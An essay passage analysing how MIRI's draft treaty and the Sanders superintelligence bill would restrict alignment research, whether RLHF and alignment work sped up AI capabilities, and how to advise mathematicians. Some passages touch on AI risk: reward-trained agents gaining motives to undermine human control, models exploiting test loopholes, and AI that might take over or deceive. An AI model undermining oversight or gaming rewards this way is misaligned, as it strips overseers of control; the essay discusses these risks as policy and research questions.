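Existing models could also do some of the research. Experimental alignment work involves a lot of programming, and Scher and colleagues note that some big technology companies were already saying in 2025 that AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code.

How much time this saves depends on how often an agent succeeds and how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person three hours, and the person has to do the rest. Trying the agent first saves time on average only if checking each attempt takes less than 90 minutes. If the agent succeeded only a quarter of the time, the limit would be 45 minutes. An agent can save a lot of time on writing a program, since checking whether it runs may take five minutes, but checking whether a new argument about machine goals is sound may take all afternoon,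 in which case the agent wastes time unless it finds something the researcher would have missed.

The date of a ban would also matter if the assistants are improving quickly, because a ban six months earlier would leave researchers with noticeably worse ones. Some of the improvement may come from better tools and instructions, which researchers could keep developing without new models. But if most of it comes from new models, an early ban would hold alignment research back. Someone who fears those models will reply that an agent better at AI research is also more dangerous.

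Researchers would also need money to run the AI assistants. An AI company can provide them to its own staff at cost, but if a ban left alignment research to universities and charities, somebody would have to cover that cost.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would allow

The treaty would be led by the United States and China, and a technical body with its own staff would run it from day to day. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They stress that the limits are best guesses. The rules that matter most for researchers are these:

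- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body must be able to examine all the code and data beforehand. Smaller runs need no approval.
- For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the upper limit is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Approval is again necessary above 10^22.
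- Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains.
- Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under constant monitoring.
- The treaty restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. This includes much better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body classes each kind of restricted research as controlled, meaning that people may do it under monitoring, or prohibited, in which case nobody may fund, teach or publish it.

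The upper limit for new models is a little below the scale of the better open models of 2025. One of these, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is what 16 H100s can do in about a week. Neither limit applies to prompting, because it doesn't change a model's weights.

The articles do not mention alignment research by name. It is legal if it stays within these rules, and most theoretical work easily would. A theory of intelligence that suggested a new way to build AI might not, since the treaty also covers approaches other than today's neural networks. The technical body can grant exemptions, which the draft calls "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exemption can even allow a run above 10^24 FLOP. The exemption for safety evaluations may not be enough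 for alignment research, because much of that research changes models rather than only testing them. The United States or China could also veto any exemption.

This gap is strange because the treaty's drafters hope to end the treaty partly through the success of alignment research. They want the research restrictions to be as narrow as possible but consider them necessary. They estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, which would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous.

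Alignment researchers would also face a good deal of supervision. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with people working near the restricted subjects. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations, including former AI laboratories. This supervision would probably extend to anybody who trains general-purpose models for a living. Some gifted graduates would not mind it, but others would choose a subject with less oversight.

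### One experiment under the treaty

The team in the earlier example counts how often a model exploits a loophole in its programming tests, before and after new training. Suppose the team uses an existing open model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of three H100s. The team can use its own chips and needs no permission, because it isn't changing the model.

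A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training the 100-billion-parameter model on a billion new tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 6% of the level at which inspectors get involved. Memory could be a problem, though. Standard methods for training every parameter need about 16 bytes of memory for each, or 1,600 gigabytes in all, and the treaty requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of such memory. The team would have to either rent time in a declared facility or use a technique that needs less memory because it changes only a small part of the model.

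Suppose the method makes the model exploit the loophole far less often, and the team wants to test whether the improvement survives the much heavier training that companies use. A run on 30 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the team has to hand over its code and data for inspection and wait for two governments to approve. A worse problem is that the run may use only methods on the whitelist, and a newly invented method won't be on it until the technical body adds it. A run on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the treaty forbids without an exemption. A trillion-parameter model would reach each limit with a tenth as much text.

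The ban could also cover some alignment research. Training a model to stop cheating on tests may make it a better programmer, and officials would have to decide whether the training method significantly advances general-purpose AI. They would probably allow a method that only closes a loophole. If they prohibited a method, the team could not publish it, and other alignment researchers could not build on it.

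The draft treaty would leave most small experiments alone but obstruct the last stage of research, testing whether a method works at the scale where it matters. Belrose predicted that governments would vet safety research during a pause for its effect on capabilities, and that this would slow it down much as the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research. The draft treaty fits this prediction for large training runs. Researchers could still make a lot of progress with small runs under the ban, but their results would be less convincing to anyone deciding whether to lift it.

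The draft is more permissive about using existing models, but the reason for this is weaker now than when it was written. Scher and colleagues allowed it because, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research. They also wrote that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control its use as well as its training. Models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may not be able to do that yet, but they are much closer than the models of 2025 were. An agent that helps an alignment team debug an experiment could also help a secret laboratory find a better training method. If frozen models are good enough to transform alignment research, inspectors will therefore want to monitor what researchers ask of them.

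The treaty proposal argues that automated alignment research would not remove the need for a long halt. It argues that early human-level AIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Those AIs would also have to be aligned already, or people would need a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. These are good reasons not to rely on a short pause, but weaker reasons to avoid using the models of 2026 as assistants during a long one, with people checking the results.

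### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) notes that it faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. But the bill shows how differently a national law might treat research.

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed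 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The threshold is ten times the treaty's upper limit for new models. During the pause, a laboratory could still train models using up to 10^25 operations. That would allow a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which the treaty would forbid. The loophole experiment could go ahead at every size described above if the open model had originally taken fewer than 10^25 operations to train. For a frontier model above the threshold, whether the experiment could go ahead would depend largely on whether officials counted further training as "development".

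*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill, lists no exemption for safety research. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also calls for the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A strict official could have applied that definition to some of the models of 2026, the ones alignment researchers would most want to keep. As Stan reports it, the bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is narrower, but people could still argue about which models meet it.

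Another provision could hurt alignment research more directly. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The difference matters because researchers who want to detect deception need a model capable of it, and a strict ban would deny them one.

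The table compares the two proposals, leaving aside exemptions and models that count as superintelligence or have the forbidden characteristics.

| Research activity | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders bill during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Allowed unless it materially advances AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Allowed |
| Running an existing model | Allowed, with monitoring of larger clusters | Allowed |
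| Further training of an existing model, up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval | Allowed if the model took less than 10^25 to train; otherwise unclear |
| Further training of an existing model, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and whitelisted methods | As above |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed if the total stays below 10^25; otherwise unclear |
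| Training a new model, up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval | Allowed |
| Training a new model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and whitelisted methods | Allowed |
| Training a new model, 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Training a new model, 10^25 FLOP or more | Forbidden | Paused |

The bill would restrict researchers much less than the treaty would, at least until the department wrote its rules. But its permanent ban on superintelligence would weaken companies' incentive to solve alignment, since doing so could not earn them the right to build one. Companies would still have to satisfy the department about their less capable models, which might be enough to keep safety teams employed but would give companies little reason to work on the hardest problem.

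### Should researchers have to ask?

In an online forum discussion of MIRI's treaty, one commenter agreed with much of the proposal but called it a mistake to ban AI research, because it would greatly slow alignment. The commenter thought the world might need to halt for decades, but was not certain of this. If alignment turned out to be easier than MIRI expects, people would be glad to have worked on it quickly. Besides more time, researchers benefit from computing power, money, talent and smarter AIs, which they can use both as assistants and as subjects for experiments. The commenter wanted governments to work out how capable a model could be without much risk, then let alignment researchers use models up to that level.

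One person pointed out in reply that the treaty's own international governing body would control most of these things. If a safety team at DARPA, the US military's research agency, could not continue without a very large experiment, it could ask that body for more computing power. A panel of independent researchers would check that the team needed it, and the body could then have a data centre built. The respondent expected governments and militaries to keep working on alignment in any case, and thought a treaty should put central control of AI first and treat such requests as exceptions.

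The draft allows requests like this, but DARPA is a difficult example because China could veto an exemption that let an American military agency train a powerful model, and would have strong reasons to do so. A university team that published its results might have a better chance of approval, particularly if it had Chinese members. Even then, researchers would have to describe an experiment in detail before knowing whether it was worth doing, but good research often starts with something that nobody would have approved.

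Negotiators could fix part of this without giving up control. The draft already lets the technical body approve certain kinds of training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP by default. If the treaty named alignment research as one of those kinds, and gave officials a deadline for adding new alignment methods to the whitelist, medium-sized alignment experiments would go ahead unless someone had a reason to stop them. Some capabilities researchers would then call their work alignment, so inspectors would still have to check what each team was doing.

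Another comment in the discussion suggested that the two sides were arguing over a trivial difference. A treaty was unlikely to take effect in under a year, and three years seemed more realistic even if the campaign for one went very well. The commenter thought that by then companies would already have reached the limit of what was safe to build, and researchers could do a great deal with the AI that existed. The claim about research is plausible, given how much there is still to learn from existing models, but the claim about companies is harder to rely on, since they could pass the limit before anyone agreed where it was.

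## Whether alignment research speeds up capabilities

A treaty that exempted alignment research would need inspectors who could recognize such research, and some supporters of a halt doubt that anyone can. A model that does what people ask is a better product, and the money it earns pays for stronger models. If alignment research usually contributes to capabilities in this way, a ban on capabilities research has to restrict much alignment research too.

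The best evidence for this view comes from Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), though Ngo does not quite hold the view himself. Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how alignment researchers did much over the past decade to advance the capabilities they feared. He calls this "pessimization", which means producing the opposite of one's stated goal. He does not propose a ban on alignment research, and he isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, since he doesn't trust himself to work out what would have happened without it. But he thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and he has given up on promoting "alignment research" as a cause.

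### How RLHF works

Ngo's causal chain starts with RLHF. A language model fresh from its main training predicts how a piece of text will continue, which is often not what a user wants. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they corrected this with the help of about 40 contractors:

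1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The main model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

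If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained hard enough to maximise the score it gives will produce high-scoring answers that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the main model drifted too far from the version produced in step 1.

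RLHF adds little knowledge to a model. It gets the model to apply what it already knows to the request, which both alignment researchers and paying customers want. The final RLHF run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 originally used to train GPT-3.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

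OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. People who argue that alignment research is product development can cite this conclusion as strong support.

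Ngo uses the result to argue that RLHF was essential to ChatGPT and that simply imitating good answers would not have been enough. He describes the larger model in the comparison as having already had supervised fine-tuning, which looks like a misreading. The paper's main chart does use a supervised 175-billion-parameter model as its baseline, but the famous comparison is with plain GPT-3, which had no training on the contractors' work. The result therefore measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and doesn't show how much RLHF contributed.

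A lesser-known result in the same paper supports Ngo's argument better. InstructGPT won about 73% of its comparisons with the supervised baseline. RLHF clearly improved on imitation, but it does not deserve sole credit for making up for a hundredfold difference in model size.

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, raised another objection, which Ngo reports in a footnote. She pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model to please raters and then judged it by how much it pleased raters. Ngo first thought this changed little, but later conceded in the comments that it could bring the factor of a hundred "a long way down".

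Ouyang and colleagues had partly dealt with this. They hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the original raters and tested them on the rest. The models were 69.6% accurate on the held-out raters, compared with 72.4% on the raters used for training. So InstructGPT had not simply learned the quirks of 40 people. However, the second group came from the same staffing companies, and a rater's preference is a poor measure of what a model can do.

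The small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. RLHF also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original training text back in. Raters liked the small model because it did what they asked, but it still had far less knowledge than the large one. RLHF made these models much easier to sell but not much more capable, so most of its effect on capabilities must come through the money it brings in.

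### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

In 2021 a team at OpenAI under John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo, who joined the company that year, remembers Schulman arguing that it counted as alignment research, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A colleague from that time commented under Ngo's essay that the honesty argument was obviously not a good reason, and that they had told the people involved.

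ChatGPT followed in November 2022. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and the methods of InstructGPT, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

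He finds the same pattern at the other leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, whose plan for a company to pause alone came up earlier, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as an alignment project and which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper proposed a general-purpose language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo points out that no such assistant existed, so Anthropic was inventing the system it meant to align.

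Ngo was present for some of this and learned the rest from colleagues and two published histories. Nobody in the long discussion under his essay seriously disputes that alignment researchers did the work, but we can't tell from this chain of events when somebody else would have done it.

### How much later would ChatGPT have come?

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credits him with foundational work on RLHF. Two months after ChatGPT came out, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

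Christiano thinks that the simplest workable way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions and train it on those judgements. He had always expected basic RLHF to break down once people could no longer tell good actions from bad ones, and he had more ambitious schemes in mind, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But every such scheme needs a model that can learn from limited, expensive human judgement, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that impractical. Somebody had to show that models could learn this way before anyone would take an interest in how the method fails.

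He also thinks the acceleration was small. He wrote that imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that safety researchers are too few and too little concerned with speed to account for much of the progress in AI. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

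Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe. In the comments, he estimated that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He attributed most of that to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. No company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by then except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

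Christiano answered that ChatGPT quickly became popular because anyone could use it and because the public didn't know how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused much the same shock, and that if neither had come out, GPT-4, released three and a half months after ChatGPT, would probably have caused it instead. He also argued that Schulman's team would have come up with RLHF, or something equally good, without help from alignment researchers.

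Habryka also complained that people who worked on RLHF had told him the work mattered because otherwise it might not happen. I find no good answer to this complaint in the exchange.

RLHF's early champions can't take credit for its benefits while excusing its side effects by saying that somebody else would have developed it anyway. A commenter under Ngo's essay called this reasoning "accounting fraud". If RLHF would have arrived a year later without them, they deserve credit for one year of its benefits and blame for one year of its harms.

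Estimates of the total effect vary widely. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own contribution. Another commenter on Ngo's essay thought the whole safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. For the ChatGPT boom alone, a speedup of a few months seems easier to defend than either estimate, because GPT-4 followed so soon. But this is a guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the boom.

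Christiano's remaining argument was that avoiding RLHF creates what he called an overhang, in which people underestimate AI for longer and investment then arrives all at once, driving faster, more abrupt progress. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up nearly every input to AI, each time assuming that some other input would limit progress. A defender of the argument answered that when AI reaches a dangerous level matters less than how fast it is improving around that point, and that AI which gets there earlier will have fewer chips to run on and so will improve more slowly. This reasoning is logically sound, but ChatGPT also caused companies to buy enormous numbers of chips, which weakens the assumption that earlier AI would have fewer of them.

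Christiano has since become more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he puts the risk of catastrophically and permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. One of his reasons is that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to maximize reward, which could give the agents a motive to undermine human control. He thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

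### The reply from Anthropic

The most detailed answer to Ngo came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge. Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change what he works on if those choices had made things worse, but he doubted that they had. He agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in hindsight.

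Marks doesn't think that "alignment" and "capabilities" are natural categories. He argues that studying one keeps raising questions about the other, and that researchers who avoid those questions do worse science. In his example, a team that tries debate without first trying RLHF can't tell whether any improvement in the model came from the arguments or only from the human ratings.

He also considers the commercial benefit unavoidable. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, such as ignoring what the user asked for, and a method that made progress on the deep problems would very likely fix some of them. So showing that a piece of alignment research made money isn't enough to condemn it, because successful research would have made money too.

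Things could also be much worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They can also help with work that no computer can check automatically, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Marks thinks all three are due in good part to the decision to build AI from language models, which some alignment researchers had favoured as the safer path. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than people expected but attributes most of this to luck. He also suspects that the safety case for language models was largely an excuse, since researchers who feared reinforcement learning should not have been the ones to apply it to language models.

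Much of Marks's case rests on a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Each generation must not take over, and must be capable and honest enough to help ensure that its successor meets the same conditions. Under this plan, small improvements in today's models are very valuable. Ngo objects that nobody can reliably tell how close a model is to taking over, so the plan will seem to be working until it fails.

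Marks, who runs an alignment team, compared alignment researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians but also make their army better at waging war. Ngo liked the comparison, set it in the years before 1914, and added that the accurate weapons attract a wave of new military spending. Marks had also conceded that applied alignment work often substitutes for capabilities work, since a company can move other staff onto it. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his results make models more valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues who don't want to help competitors. These admissions complicate attempts to draw a legal line around alignment research.

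Some evidence suggests that it may be possible to draw a line between alignment and capabilities research. *Safetywashing* found that about half the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, according to one of its researchers in the same discussion. These included tests of whether a model gives answers people prefer. A high correlation means that stronger models do better on the test without anybody working on safety, but it does not show that work on the test makes models stronger. The other half of the benchmarks measured something more separate from capabilities, and an inspector could ask researchers to report the correlation before relying on their word.

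### Stop, or carry on cautiously?

A short 2024 post on LessWrong concluded that safety research should stop. Its author argued that the research was still solving easy problems, while companies got the results for free and used them to move faster. The author also argued that fixing the easy failures would leave only those that people could neither understand nor anticipate.

One reply relied on head counts. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would rise by at most 10%. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, their own work could slow by 50%. This argument is weak because it assumes that the two groups have the same effect per person. If Ngo is right, a handful of people who took the prospect of powerful AI seriously before others did had an influence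 on capabilities far out of proportion to their number.

A better test, raised in the same discussion, is whether safety research brings working alignment closer by more than it brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose alignment is 20 years away and dangerous AI is ten. Research that takes three years off the first figure and one off the second narrows the gap from ten years to eight. If it takes one year off each, the gap stays at ten years, and everyone has a year less to do anything else about it.

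This suggests a way to choose projects. Raemon, a commenter on Ngo's essay, argued that companies will fix the problems that show up in their products with or without help from altruists, so people who care about the long-term danger should work on problems that nobody would pay to solve. Someone objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not obvious enough for the world to stop until it is solved. That seems right, so early work on visible problems has some value, though less than it appears to have.

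Partial success can also do harm by making a release acceptable to a company. Suppose a company will release a model if it believes the chance of catastrophe is under 10%, because its own managers bear only a small part of the loss. Its latest model stands at 20%, so it waits. Alignment research brings the figure down to 8%, and the company goes ahead. The research has made the model much safer and the world more dangerous, since the risk from a model that nobody releases is close to zero. (In practice, a model can also do damage inside the company that made it.)

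The dispute resumed in 2026, after PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a treaty to halt frontier AI, held a conference in Washington to train volunteers as lobbyists. One of the group's talking points was that it cautiously supports some technical safety work. A reader of one attendee's report found the caution absurd and joked that, in the worst case, somebody might work out how to build AGI safely, which would greatly advance capabilities.

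The attendee, who works at MIRI but was writing in a personal capacity, guessed that PauseAI's reasons were that some safety work is capabilities research under another name, and that some depends so heavily on AI companies for computing power and model access that the companies can steer it. The attendee supported many kinds of alignment research, including interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, even if it sometimes helps to train smarter models. But the attendee opposed attempts to automate AI research, comparing them to a cup that contains some medicine but is mostly poison.

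The reader thought that such projects, if they were bad, were bad because they were poor alignment research. Alignment mattered so much more to the reader than a slight acceleration that doubtful projects should go ahead. The reader also argued that a worried researcher who quits barely slows AI progress, because many others see no danger and chips get cheaper every year, and that only an international agreement could stop AI.

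So the two agreed about interpretability, and probably about most actual projects. They also both had in mind a world without the treaty that PauseAI wants.

### What changes under an enforced ban

If governments enforce a ban on training more capable models, the main harm in Ngo's history largely disappears. ChatGPT sped up AI by attracting money, but under a ban, a company whose model suddenly becomes more popular can't spend the proceeds on training a stronger one, and its rivals can't respond by training their own. The company could still spend the money on lobbying to end the ban, or on chips if the ban doesn't restrict them.

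Alignment research could still bring the danger closer once the ban ended, but the trade is much better. In an earlier example, dangerous AI was three years away when a ban began, and researchers who worked through a ten-year ban had 13 years in all. If their work also produces methods that cut the three years to one, they still have 11 years, compared with three if they had stopped for the ban. They lose research time overall only if their work shortens the period after the ban by more than the length of the ban. That could happen with the pauses of a few months that companies have discussed. With a six-month pause, the same methods would leave researchers with a year and a half instead of three years.

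A store of unused methods makes the end of a ban more dangerous, because it would add to the sudden jump in capability that Belrose expects from cheaper chips. Christiano worried that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, and a ban would create one deliberately. Governments can insist on small steps if they choose to end the ban, but nobody can if it collapses, and society might then have one year to react instead of three.

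A ban does least to prevent harm from secret programmes. One of Ngo's commenters expected classified research to continue even if commercial research stopped. A hidden laboratory would be short of chips, so it would benefit most from methods that, like RLHF, need little compute and get more out of a small model. But whether published alignment research makes such a laboratory more dangerous depends on which danger one fears. A method that succeeds in making an AI obey its operators lowers the chance that the laboratory loses control of it but raises the chance that the operators use it to seize power. If all open alignment research stopped, the laboratory would probably still have its capable model and know less about how to control it.

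Secrecy might help keep alignment research from speeding up capabilities. One participant in the 2024 discussion wanted safety laboratories to be able to threaten departing staff with prison, as military projects can, because researchers who change jobs take their results with them. MIRI had already chosen to keep its research private unless it had a reason to publish. Marks objects that secret research is worse because outsiders can't check it or build on it. Reviewing only new training methods before publication would harm the science less than general secrecy, and under a ban a delay of some months would hurt researchers much less than it does now.

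A limit on computing power would not solve this problem either. The supervised and RLHF runs for the largest InstructGPT model used about 65 petaflop/s-days, or 5.6 × 10^21 operations. That is little more than half the threshold below which MIRI's draft treaty would require no approval, though the draft's rules on research might still restrict the method. The next technique that makes existing models far more useful could take just as little compute. If the ban is supposed to stop models from becoming more capable, inspectors will have to test how further training changes them as well as measure the amount of training.

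During a ban, no company can decide that 8% is good enough for release, but governments will face the same choice when they consider lifting the ban. Alignment methods that make models polite, helpful and apparently honest could persuade governments to lift it too early, particularly if the public likes those models and wants better ones. RLHF gives reason for concern, because raters strongly preferred a model that had learned to give answers they liked.

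These remaining harms justify restricting only a fairly small part of alignment research. Training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable would need review, whatever their inventors called them. So would systems built to automate alignment research, since Ngo and the MIRI employee are right that an AI good at either alignment or capabilities research will be good at the other. Most theory, most interpretability research and most tests of existing models give a secret laboratory little it could use. The main reason to worry about this work was that it helped fund the next model, which it no longer does under a ban.

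## The case for steering gifted people away from alignment research

Even if alignment research does no harm during a ban, it may be a poor use of exceptionally gifted people. Some supporters of a ban expect today's researchers to fail no matter how much time they have. They would rather the most gifted recruits work for the ban itself or on human intelligence amplification. The question became practical in July 2026 because some of the world's best mathematicians were wondering what to do with the rest of their careers.

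### What to tell the mathematicians

AI had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had spent years on. After one such result in the spring, the mathematician Thomas Bloom predicted similar successes in many other areas. The next came on 10 July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Later that month, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he most loves being the first to solve a hard problem, and that he now worries the field is in jeopardy.

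*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by an academic mathematician, started a long discussion on LessWrong about how to advise such people. The mathematician wrote that researchers who had run leading groups for decades were going to OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes", meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity. A year earlier, colleagues had only stared when the mathematician tried to explain *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Now they still stared, but then asked what they should do, and the mathematician had no good answer. This account rests almost entirely on private conversations, so we can't tell from it how many people were leaving.

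The mathematician mainly wanted to persuade colleagues not to join the AI companies, and called recruiting them to alignment "much more of a stretch goal". Talking to people one at a time had worked fairly well, and about 20 friends and colleagues had come to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. But those conversations depended on trust, and the mathematician doubted the approach would work on strangers.

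Asking people to refrain from something is also harder than giving them something to do. One participant pointed out that mathematicians rarely make a problem worse by working on it, so they may find it odd that a well-meaning person could do harm by trying to help with AI. Another thought that people struggle to admit a danger is real when they see nothing they can do about it.

Some mathematicians were already telling colleagues to stay away from AI companies. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had proved that "nonsofic" groups exist, settling a question from 1999, Chu's *Mathematicians need to act* urged mathematicians not to collaborate with such companies. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* lists Chu's prescriptions, which include refusing the companies' jobs, gifts and partnerships.

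Safety jobs at those companies are a harder case. According to the July discussion, Tsimerman had left to do safety work at OpenAI. Two years earlier, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) had asked a careers organisation to stop sending people there. Raemon thought OpenAI had broken its promises to its safety team and that only a few people, with a clear plan, could do any good inside it. The job board's manager replied that it listed only security and direct safety roles, and that keeping models from leaking was useful even if the employer was reckless. One commenter was 55% confident that a "safety" role at OpenAI had much to do with preventing catastrophe, and 25% confident that it would prevent more danger than it caused. Someone with those estimates could support alignment research and still turn people away from many of the jobs in it.

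### Why three times as much research might not be enough

One participant recalled that between about 2012 and 2014, MIRI said alignment was more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and tried to break it into puzzles that mathematicians would enjoy. They asked whether someone should write up the open problems again.

The most pessimistic answer came from TsviBT, who spent about a decade on the hardest problems in alignment and now works on intelligence amplification. TsviBT thought alignment was more a philosophical problem about what minds are than a mathematical one, and did not think it was feasible to direct newcomers to the parts that matter. Take all the alignment research of the past two decades and "multiply that by 3", TsviBT wrote, and it would still not come close to a solution.

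TsviBT's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* gives the reasoning behind this. Minds are large, their parts depend on one another, and much about them is so unfamiliar that people lack the concepts to describe it. Nobody can give recruits the important problems because nobody has stated them ("There's no list"). Recruits have to find the assumptions they have borrowed from other people, and then doubt them. As training, TsviBT suggests repeatedly inventing a complete proposal for a safe AI and working out the fundamental reason it must fail.

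A researcher who cannot yet say clearly what the problem is will have trouble getting a grant, a mentor or colleagues, so few people have much incentive to work this way. Most recruits therefore drift towards tidy experiments or theorems, which TsviBT compares to searching under a streetlight. If that is right, tripling the amount of research would mostly add work on the wrong questions.

TsviBT called the estimate "very rough and grim" and acknowledged that it might be a delusion. But a much more hopeful writer's figures also imply that three times the research would not be enough. *How hard a problem is alignment?* gives the earlier estimate that alignment is 10% to 20% solved, and three times that is 30% to 60%. The same writer's middle figure for research so far is 10,000 person-years. Tripling it would take another 20,000, which a thousand people could supply during a 20-year ban. The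 two writers disagree about whether the field would then be far along or hardly any closer to a solution.

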